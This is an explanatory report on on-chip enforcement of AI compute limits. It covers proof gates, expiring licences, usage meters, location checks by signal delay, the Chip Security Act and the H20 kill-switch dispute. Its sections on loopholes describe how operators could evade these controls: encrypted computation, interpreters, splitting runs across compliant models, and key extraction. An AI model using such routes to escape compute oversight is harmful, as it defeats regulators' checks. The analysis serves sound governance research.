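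In 2023, USC Viterbi's *TREBUCHET* estimated that encrypted computation requires roughly 100,000 times the resources of ordinary computation. More recent measurements vary widely. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that plans encrypted inference across several GPUs and is also fast on one. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a narrower scheme for models that analyse DNA.

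| Task | Source | Encrypted time | Ordinary time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier on one B200 | Jayashankar and colleagues | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | About 230 times |
| Llama 3 8B reads 128 tokens on one B200 | Jayashankar and colleagues | 241 s | 0.02 s | About 12,000 times |
| The same on one H100 | Fan and colleagues | 366 s | 0.03 s* | About 12,000 times |
| The same on one H100 | You and colleagues | 94.5 s | 0.03 s* | About 3,000 times |
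| DNA model reads 1,024 tokens | *CipherGenome* | 5.03 s | 1.33 s | 3.8 times |

*Ordinary time from Jayashankar and colleagues.

Generating an answer takes much longer than processing the prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) estimates 1.61 minutes for each new token from Llama 3 8B on an A100, so a 500-token answer would take more than 13 hours.

The *CipherGenome* result suggests that the slowdown isn't fixed. The scheme avoids bootstrapping, though it needs a GPU on both the client and the server. Specialized chips may also help. Intel says its Heracles chip does encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. But a Xeon is a slow baseline, and Jayashankar and colleagues found that eight B200 GPUs already matched the simulated speed of one proposed encryption chip and came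 within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest.

The next table applies these slowdowns to two training jobs, assuming the chips run at their theoretical peak. The last row is a rough guide because it assumes encrypted training would slow down as much as encrypted reading does.

| Slowdown | 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^18 FLOP on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days | 6 minutes |
| 100 times | 1.6 years | 11 hours |
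| 12,000 times | 190 years | 53 days |

Nobody could hide a frontier training run this way with present methods, but a patient operator might hide a small one, especially with a faster scheme.

A gate that refused all encrypted computation would block legitimate uses. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that a hospital could have an outside company analyse genetic data without revealing the data to it, and that a law firm could search a client's documents without reading them all. Both uses can tolerate a one-minute wait for an answer.

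### Who has to produce the proof

Disguising a workload works best against a verifier that has to detect violations. Petrie and Aarne consider a guarantee processor that scans unmodified jobs and infers what they are from signs such as clock cycles, power use and communication patterns. An operator who doesn't mind being caught can keep modifying a forbidden job until the scanner accepts it, but cheating unnoticed is harder because every failed attempt risks exposure. Keeping the scanner's rules secret would help, but Petrie and Aarne think they would be difficult to keep from a state and impossible to keep secret under agreements that depend on openness.

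Unlike a scanner, a proof gate requires the operator to show that the job complies. It refuses unreadable code unless the code comes with a valid proof, so obfuscation defeats a scanner much more easily than a proof gate. The drawback is that the gate also refuses some harmless jobs, as Rice's theorem suggests it will.

Unreadable code can still pass if the property is provable. Suppose the operator puts a guard on every write in an obfuscated program, so that the program writes to address a only if a lies in scratch memory. The verification condition for each write is

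*if start ≤ a < end, then start ≤ a < end*

where *start* and *end* mark the limits of scratch memory. This is true however the program calculated a. The same proof works for an interpreter, because it covers every input and a hidden program is just another input. Whatever the interpreter runs, the named model's weights stay unchanged. A proven limit on operations holds for the same reason, since everything the hidden program does is also work that the interpreter does.

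But neither proof rules out training another model in scratch memory, the loophole described earlier, so a gate that enforced only the weight rule would admit the interpreter. If the specification also forbids learning from earlier prompts, the operator of an interpreter that keeps data between prompts cannot prove compliance, because some inputs would make it learn, and the gate will refuse it. The interpreter objection therefore applies to weak specifications rather than to proofs.

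A rule that workloads must conform to a declared architecture is particularly easy to get wrong. An interpreter satisfies it if the declared architecture is the interpreter's own compute graph, so the rule has to state which graphs are acceptable. On the example server, specifying the named model's graph and the hash of its weights would be enough. With those fixed, the only interpreter left on the accelerators is the language model itself, which needs billions of operations for each step of a program it interprets.

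Restricted languages are meant to leave out the features an interpreter needs. In a framework without data-dependent loops, an interpreter could imitate only programs short enough to finish within the declared operations. But the host could submit a series of jobs, feeding each result into the next, which recreates the loop outside the chip. The two-command framework for the example server largely avoids this, but it would be useless to a developer who wants to train something new.

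### Systems assembled from compliant parts

Even a perfect specification for each job can miss what people build from the results. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG devices have little information about where their inputs come from or what happens to their outputs. Someone could train another model on the example server's answers, using chips without a gate, even though the server complied with the weight rule throughout.

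Exporting weights creates the most direct loophole. A developer who can copy finished weights to ordinary chips can train them further or merge them with the weights of other models. Petrie and colleagues judge, without measurements, that this is somewhat unlikely to improve a model more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. They therefore suggest setting conservative thresholds for what may leave the devices. By that reasoning, a regulator worried about models trained with 10^26 FLOP would allow exports only up to about 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the lower figure in about 14 hours, so the rule would affect many more models.

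Keeping weights on the devices doesn't close the second loophole, because a model that can't release any output is useless. A developer could train several models separately, each within the limit, and have ordinary software send each question to whichever model handles it best. If each of n models used at most L operations, the guaranteed limit for the whole system is

*total operations ≤ n × L*

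Ten models of 10^26 FLOP each would make a system of 10^27 FLOP. The accelerators cannot easily detect that the model they are running is one of ten. The models exchange almost no data, whereas in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model the router works inside each layer and the accelerators constantly exchange data that an interlock could log. The software could also repeatedly pass one model's answer to another.

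Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model, and say that smaller parts should, intuitively, limit how intelligent the whole can be. If so, lower limits for each part would still be effective. But they offer no measurements to support this, and the right limit depends on n, which a chip can't detect.

Two of their other remedies would supply some of the missing information. The first is an authenticated connection between a human user and the model, which would make it harder for a developer to pass off one model's output as a question from a person. It would also hinder legitimate software that calls a model automatically, including AI agents. The second is for developers to report basic facts about each training run and the model's intended use. A regulator could then look for suspicious patterns, such as many similar runs at the same time. A developer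 could lie about a run's purpose, but would then have to keep the story consistent with how people later used the model.

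## How proof gates differ from licences, usage meters and location checks

Most controls that governments have considered for AI chips never examine the workload. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates three things a government might verify about an exported chip: its location, its user and its use. A proof gate checks the use. Licences, usage meters, networking limits and location checks mainly concern where chips are, who may run them and how much work they do. These controls are easier to build because they need far less information about the workload.

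### Licences that run out

In offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a regulator's signed permission that hasn't been used up. It can check the permission without an internet connection. Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed the idea in reports published in January 2024. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update.

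Petrie's licence is a small file that names one chip and contains the licence's own serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts, it checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. It then stores the new serial number, adds the allowance to a meter, and runs normally. The meter counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it blocks all computation.

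The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, it lasts

*10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days*

The chip never needs to identify the job, so Petrie thinks this design is probably simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads.

The hard part is preventing an owner from reusing a licence. Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, 5.8-day licences would run out for good after 19 months. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and a stolen chip could keep working for up to that long. The chip also loses the rest of its current allowance whenever it loses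 power, which uses up fuses faster. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply. It would then not need to remember old licences, but the system would be more complex.

An owner might also save up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could issue more licences only after receiving signed evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones. Petrie would let chip manufacturers deliver licences but not decide who gets them, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity.

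NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features this design needs. Petrie estimated that a first prototype would take three months and a more robust one would take six. But nobody appears to have put such a licence into a commercial AI chip, and a firmware implementation would still be vulnerable to physical attack.

### Meters and fixed sets

A licence of this kind contains a simple usage meter. A meter can also work without a licence, by reporting what the chip has done. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip signs its readings with its own private key, so a verifier can confirm which chip produced them.

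Hours and clock cycles are easy to count, but a meter that counts them can't distinguish an hour of weather forecasting from an hour of training. Petrie and Aarne propose counting operations, which better indicates the size of a training run. Owners might also tamper with the wires that carry the readings. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks on the chip and cancelling the rest of the licence if their readings differ. AI chips can already count their own cycles, but signed readings that a regulator could rely on are still mostly at the design stage.

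Fixed sets limit how many chips can work together. The manufacturer assembles a group of accelerators that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. In a more flexible version, each chip checks another chip's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips each one may connect to.

A slow outside connection hinders training across groups of accelerators because the groups have to keep combining their gradients. For a model with 10 billion weights, the gradients take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If two groups can exchange only 10 megabytes a second, each training step waits 2,000 seconds, and 100,000 steps take more than six years. The same connection is fast enough to serve customers, since an answer is only a few kilobytes of text. If a developer could compress the gradients a hundredfold,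 the total wait in training would fall to 23 days. O'Gara and colleagues expect improvements in decentralised training to weaken these limits.

They also describe an attack in which a few compromised chips could act as a bridge that carries averaged gradients between sets, whereas defeating licensing requires an attacker to compromise every chip he uses. Technicians also need a secure way to replace broken chips in a set. Servers with fast internal links are common, and management software can already show how a cluster is connected, but a limit that the cluster's owner cannot bypass is still only a proposal.

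### Location from signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time t limits how far away the chip can be:

*distance ≤ c × t / 2*

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be there too. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds would not show which city the chip is in, because it could be in Shenzhen or behind a slow connection in Kuala Lumpur.

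A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. The exception is a smuggler who extracts the chip's private key and puts it in a computer near the server.

This method is much closer to practical use than licences or fixed sets. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated it on H100s using ordinary cloud servers. GPS would work less well because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. The article cites IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

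Making a location check more accurate does not bring it closer to proving anything about a workload. The content of the reply depends on the chip's key and the random number, and its timing depends on distance and the network. The chip sends the same kind of reply whether it is forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model, so in terms of the rule *check(W, C, S)*, the reply contains no information about W. It can help an inspector find a chip, but the inspector would need another method to examine the job.

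### Comparison with a proof gate

| Mechanism | What the chip must know about the workload | What it stops | What information leaves the site | Who decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Nothing | All work, once the allowance runs out | Chip IDs and whatever the application form requires | The regulator, at each renewal | Everything the chip does between renewals |
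| Usage meter | Nothing for hours; the number of operations for a FLOP count | Nothing by itself | Signed totals | Whoever receives the totals | The purpose of the work; chips without meters |
| Fixed set | Nothing, only which chips exchange data | Fast communication outside the set | Usually nothing; chip IDs if the limit changes | The manufacturer or regulator that sets the limit | Jobs that fit within one set; slow training across several |
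| Location check | Nothing | Nothing by itself | The chip's ID and the timing of its reply | The authority or company that runs the servers | Who uses the chip, and for what |
| Proof gate | The programs, and the weights if the specification names them | Any job without a valid proof | Nothing about the job | Whoever writes the specification | Anything the specification omits, usually including the chip's owner and location |

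A licensed chip needs no information about the job it runs, but the regulator may still ask applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.

### Three cases

Suppose a smuggler moves the example server from Malaysia to China, where its new owner runs only the named model. A proof gate would let the job run because the code and weights comply. Petrie's example licence would stop the server within six days if the owner had no other licences saved and the regulator refused to renew it. But the regulator would first have to learn that the server was missing, and the smuggler may keep applying in the original buyer's name. A location check would reveal a problem because replies would arrive late or not at all, but the server would keep running. A meter would show ordinary use. A fixed set would make no difference because all eight accelerators moved together, although it would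 reduce the value of chips sold separately.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 licensed H100s may train models with up to 10^26 FLOP but trains one with 10^27. The chips are where they should be, so they pass a location check. With one example licence per chip, the cluster could perform about 10^26 FLOP at its theoretical peak. The developer therefore needs at least ten rounds of licences, but training ten models at the permitted limit would take just as many. A meter that counts hours can't distinguish the one oversized model from the ten permitted ones. A count that follows the data from chip to chip could show that all the work went into one model, but a separate mechanism would have to stop the run.

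A fixed set of chips limits how fast a developer can train more than how large the training run can be. If the set holds all 100,000 chips, the developer can finish the permitted run in 6 days and the forbidden one in 58. With only 1,000 chips in a set, even the permitted run takes 1.6 years. A proof gate can refuse any job that lacks a proven bound below 10^26, but it also needs a rule about incoming data to prevent the developer from splitting the forbidden run into ten compliant jobs.

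Suppose an approved data centre loads a forbidden model of the same size as the permitted one. Its licences are valid, its chips haven't moved, its usage is normal, and its network hasn't changed, so none of the four simpler mechanisms can distinguish the two models. A proof gate can if its specification includes the hash of the permitted weights, but a signed allowlist would work just as well.

The same gap lets a forbidden user rent a permitted chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres, so the chips never have to cross a border. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access. Enforcing it depends on knowing who the customers are, and neither a location check nor a proof about the code reveals that.

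### Combining the mechanisms

Of the three, only licences can stop a chip, but most of the evidence of wrongdoing comes from meters and location checks. Petrie and Aarne's idea is to combine the two by renewing permission only after evidence of compliant use. For example, a regulator might renew a licence only if the chip had answered a location check in time, its signed meter reading was below a limit, and an auditor had accepted receipts for its recent jobs. Petrie adds random inspections, after which the regulator would stop issuing licences for any missing chips.

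*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes building several of these conditions into firmware, so that a chip would disable itself if it were moved without authorisation or tampered with, or if its licence expired. It describes this as likely to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not as a complete replacement for export controls.

Even with perfect evidence, a conditional licence lets a forbidden job run until the next renewal. During an 18-day licence, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, again at their theoretical peak. To limit them to 10^25 operations, each licence could last only about 14 hours. If each licence used up an eFuse, a chip with 100 spare eFuses would run out in 58 days. Frequent renewal would therefore require a better counter or fresh authorisation from the regulator each time, and an owner whose connection failed could lose a day's work.

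A gate could also require both a valid licence and an accepted proof before running a workload, using the licence to guard against smuggled servers and the proof to guard against forbidden models. Licensing and proof gates both need protected firmware, a trusted public key and a reliable way to halt the accelerator, so work on licensing could supply part of a proof gate. The checker, the specification and the proofs would still have to be developed.

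### Law and practice in December 2026

US lawmakers have focused on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop buyers abroad from diverting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The department must also require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in permitted hands, including when there are signs of tampering.

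The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, location checks through a trusted server, and other methods the department may choose. A later draft from that August (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The 2026 committee text requires only verification of diversion, so the department could accept audits instead of location checks.

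Rehman objects that the text calls for periodic inspections, which need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A replica without the real chip's key would fail a signed location check.

The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Under the committee's version, a study of stronger mechanisms could take two years, and the department would then have up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones until late 2030. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the committee's version would cost the government $12 million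 from 2026 to 2031.

By 11 November, the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to be included in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland also cited people familiar with the talks as saying that the Act had changed little. The package was due within days but still had to pass Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

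In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements unproven and possibly unworkable. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. The industry also wants the system validated at global scale before any mandate. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, points out that this request is circular, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

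NVIDIA has meanwhile begun to require some tracking itself. It introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 and released it generally the following May. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings on power, temperature, memory traffic and utilisation to NVIDIA's cloud service, and shows operators where their GPUs are. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

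Some of the readings that NVIDIA's monitoring software collects resemble those that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. But NVIDIA presents them as a way to find faults and wasted capacity, and the software doesn't control which jobs run. Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it can't disable a GPU and that a smuggler could decline to install it.

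The company has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, it began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has given the neoclouds no deadline, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated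 penalty for refusing.

Foster wants to go further than tracking. Reuters reported in 2025 that his original plan also called for rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting.

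## Chips that stop by default and the kill-switch dispute

Foster's planned licence would stop a processor unless somebody kept renewing its permission to run. Engineers call this design fail-closed, meaning that the chip stops working when a check fails or the chip can't perform it. A fail-open design lets the work continue. Either can be the right choice, since a bank vault should stay locked during a power cut but a fire exit should open.

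The designers of a gate have to make this choice for several kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | If the chip fails closed | If the chip fails open |
|---|---|---|
| A job arrives without a proof | The job doesn't run, even if it is harmless | The job runs, so proofs become optional |
| The checker crashes | No new job runs until someone repairs the checker | Anyone who can crash the checker can run anything |
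| The ruleset expires | The chip locks or falls back on a minimal set of rules | The owner can avoid new rules by never updating |
| The connection to the authority fails | The chip stops when it next needs permission | The owner can escape control by unplugging a cable |

A chip that fails closed won't run a job if its checker gives no verdict, but it will run one if the checker accepts a false proof, because the chip detects no problem.

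A gate can also treat these failures differently. The example server could refuse every unproven kernel but keep running after losing its connection, since it can check proofs locally.

### Permission that runs out

An owner can block an order to stop, but an owner whose licence is about to expire gains nothing by blocking messages, because that also blocks the next licence. Petrie and colleagues therefore describe an expiring licence as the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

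Petrie and Aarne would also use licences to force updates. Each licence would state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, and a chip with an older version would stop. For isolated data centres, they suggest a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only, so that licences could come in without any data going out.

The length of a licence limits both how long honest owners' chips can work through an outage and how long a cheat's chips can work after the authority cuts them off. Suppose each licence lasts L days and owners renew when m days remain. If the licensing service fails, every chip can keep working for at least m days. But if the authority cuts off an owner who has just renewed, that owner's chips keep working for L days. Since m can't exceed L, any schedule that protects honest owners from a month-long outage also gives a cheat who has just renewed at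 least a month.

If 90-day licences were renewed 30 days early, for example, the licensing service could be down for a month without stopping any chips. But in 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations at their theoretical peak, enough for fifteen training runs of 10^26 operations each. One-day licences would reduce that to less than a fifth of one run, but an outage lasting a day would stop every chip.

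### Fixed rules, outside control and backdoors

People use "kill switch" for several different things. A chip that blocks unproven work under permanent rules doesn't let anyone choose when to cut off its owner, so a job with a valid proof today will still run next year. A chip with an expiring licence gives an authority that choice, and the buyer can know this before buying. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that the owner hasn't agreed to. Either kind of chip could contain one, and so could a chip with no gate.

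Anyone who can change a proof gate's specification and make chip owners accept the change can disable their chips. For example, an authority could stop every language model on these chips by requiring a proof that a model's answers are always harmless, which nobody can supply. A new rule could also target one country, as in Aarne and Petrie's example of a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by a particular state. If updates are voluntary, owners can ignore the new rule.

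If the rules expire, the authority can lock the chips without writing a new rule, by refusing to sign the next update and waiting. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then withhold its signature, which would disable everyone else's chips.

One remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the existing rules when they can't agree on new ones. If a single signature is enough, no state can force concessions from the others by blocking an extension. But a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, any two states can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

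Location checks can become off switches in the same way. If a chip can run only after a trusted server confirms its location, whoever controls the server can disable the chip by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the chips' requests anonymous, so the server can't single out a particular chip, and letting chips use servers that belong to several states.

The circuit that responds to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An authority could then make a chip refuse work but not destroy it.

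### The dispute over the H20

In the summer of 2025, American officials were discussing ways to locate exported chips. The Chip Security Act was before Congress, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that would let manufacturers control them.

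Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American AI experts who had reportedly said that NVIDIA's location and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents. The statement didn't describe a particular flaw, and a company's ability to build a remote shutdown is not evidence that it has put one in a product.

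NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., soon went further in a blog post. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that the company's GPUs do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches.

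Reber mainly objected that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He pointed out that NVIDIA's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He also recalled the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government's access made users trust the system less. Reber compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He did not object to monitoring software that customers knowingly use and can control.

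Part of this argument is about controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", and a published licence requirement would not work that way. But the parking-brake comparison applies even if the buyer knows about the remote control. The Clipper Chip is a less exact parallel because it let the government read messages, while a licensing authority needs no access to a chip's data. Still, a central store of keys and a central licensing service would both attract attackers.

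Supporters of location checks replied that they were asking for something else, and Transformer pointed out that timing a chip's reply requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The Chip Security Act didn't require them either. This addresses Reber's objection to tracking but not to licences. Aarne and Petrie, who do support stronger controls, had proposed protections against backdoors that April. They wanted an open design that rival states could inspect, with enforcement limited to specialised AI chips. A hospital that relied on such chips in a data centre could still lose access to them.

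### From denial to compulsory tracking

Despite NVIDIA's denials, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025). When NVIDIA announced location software that December, it again said there was no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*.

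The term "kill switch" took on another meaning in July 2026. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, described a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow down or shut off AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines could reach $20 million a day. A developer could comply by shutting down its service, which wouldn't require special chip features.

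In 2025, Reber defended monitoring software partly because it was optional, but in November 2026 NVIDIA made its own monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The software still can't stop a chip, and TecnoAndroid notes that its code is open source. Foster's planned licence would go much further than this software.

### Security, sovereignty and sales

The damage hackers could do depends on how the off switch works. If chips were designed to shut down on command, someone who stole the signing key could stop every chip that received the thief's messages. If chips instead needed licences that expire, the thief could issue extra licences, which would let forbidden work continue. To stop chips, the thief would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out, or trick owners into loading a licence that required a nonexistent version of the rules. A flaw in the chip's own licence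 check would be more dangerous, because one attack might work on every chip with that firmware.

The sovereignty objection is harder to answer, because a country that relies on foreign licences can lose its computing power in a political dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But one friendly state could then keep a violator's chips running.

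Some states might want the power to disable each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI computing. A country falling behind could use this threat to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. Licences could also help when a government says it has lost some chips and its rivals suspect it has hidden them. If everyone could verify that the missing chips had no licences, the loss would matter less.

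NVIDIA said the H20 had no kill switch, and Chinese authorities discouraged its use anyway. The case therefore doesn't directly show that kill switches reduce sales, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. The authorities may also have had reasons unrelated to a suspected kill switch. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism rose after American officials said that the H20 wasn't advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth. By August 2026, NVIDIA's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, The Standard reports, but American export controls had also restricted those sales.

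Suspicion alone can lose a chipmaker sales. After the American memory manufacturer Micron failed a Chinese cybersecurity review in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. A publicly announced off switch under American control would presumably make Chinese buyers even warier, and perhaps buyers in friendlier countries too.

### Enforcement and credible promises

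The case for on-chip enforcement is strongest for actors whom punishment doesn't deter. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorists, who may be indifferent to punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. On-chip enforcement also lets a state make a promise that it can't suddenly break.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether two rival states would keep an agreement on AI. For each state, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth U, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the state that cheated first wins with probability w. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

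*U × (1 − d) × w < 1*

If U is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, w must be below about 74 percent. Raising U to 2 lowers the threshold to 56 percent, so the result depends heavily on how much states want to win.

Automatic enforcement can make cheating more attractive in this model. If states only verify each other's behaviour, the victim can abandon the rules as soon as it discovers the cheating. But the victim's chips stay locked if the chips themselves enforce the rules, so a state that has secretly learned to bypass the enforcement gains a longer lead. With U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, raising w from 60 to 80 percent raises the left side of the formula from 0.81 to 1.08, which makes cheating worthwhile.

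Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. But if it did collapse, everyone would have many unrestricted chips ready for a race.

### Work that a chip always permits

When a chip's permission runs out, it could revert to the baseline ruleset described earlier, the permanent minimum of work that no authority can forbid, instead of stopping completely. This would make an outage less harmful.

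Petrie and Aarne mention a fallback that reduces the accelerator's performance, but it is hard to decide how much performance to allow. At 10 percent of their theoretical peak speed, 100,000 H100s could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. A much lower speed would prevent this but would be almost as disruptive as a complete stop.

A fallback that ran only approved models would stop a frontier training run but could let a hospital's image-reading service continue. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that major states would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely. They also expect baseline rulesets to be very hard to build into early devices.

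Exempting small clusters is simpler. Restricting every small cluster would achieve little, because people with bad intentions can usually get a small amount of unrestricted computing power. Before applying the exemption, the chips would have to verify which other chips belonged to the cluster and confirm that its outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger one. The example server would be an obvious candidate for the exemption.

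The exemption becomes riskier over time if developers learn to train models with less computation. Suppose it covers clusters of 64 H100s. At its theoretical peak, such a cluster can perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in a year, or 4 percent of a 10^26 limit. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years the same cluster could do in a year what would take about 1.3 × 10^26 operations today.

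An authority could not reliably tighten a permanent exemption, or repair a security flaw in the fallback mode that a chip enters without a licence, because owners who benefit would have a strong reason to refuse the update. Withholding a licence wouldn't help, because the chip would revert to the flawed fallback. The manufacturer could correct new chips, but the old ones might remain useful for years. If the authority could force a repair, it could also force owners to give up the work that the fallback was supposed to guarantee.

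Aarne and Petrie discuss another limit on the authority's power, a ratchet that allows the rules only to become more permissive. Designers could create one by making updates voluntary, since owners would install the ones that gave them more freedom. Because rules that were too loose would be hard to correct, a ratchet would have to start with severe restrictions, such as a ban on all large workloads, and add exceptions as people learned which workloads were safe.

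### Promises that owners make themselves

With the binding commitments mentioned earlier, owners lock rules onto their own chips for a fixed period, so no outside authority needs to control the chips. When a commitment expires, the restrictions end and the chips keep working, so nobody can disable them by withholding a signature.

Two rival companies might each commit for one year not to train models above a certain size. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing such commitments before they expire. If both companies always renewed three months early, a missed renewal would give the other side three months' warning. To avoid the problem of who commits first, the companies could take turns restricting their chips in batches. If each had 100,000 chips and restricted 10,000 at a time, neither would ever have more than 10,000 more chips under restriction than the other.

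A mistake in the rules would last no longer than the commitment, so it would be less serious than one in a permanent fallback. But these commitments require owners who want to reassure somebody, so they are much better suited to rival companies or states than to smugglers.
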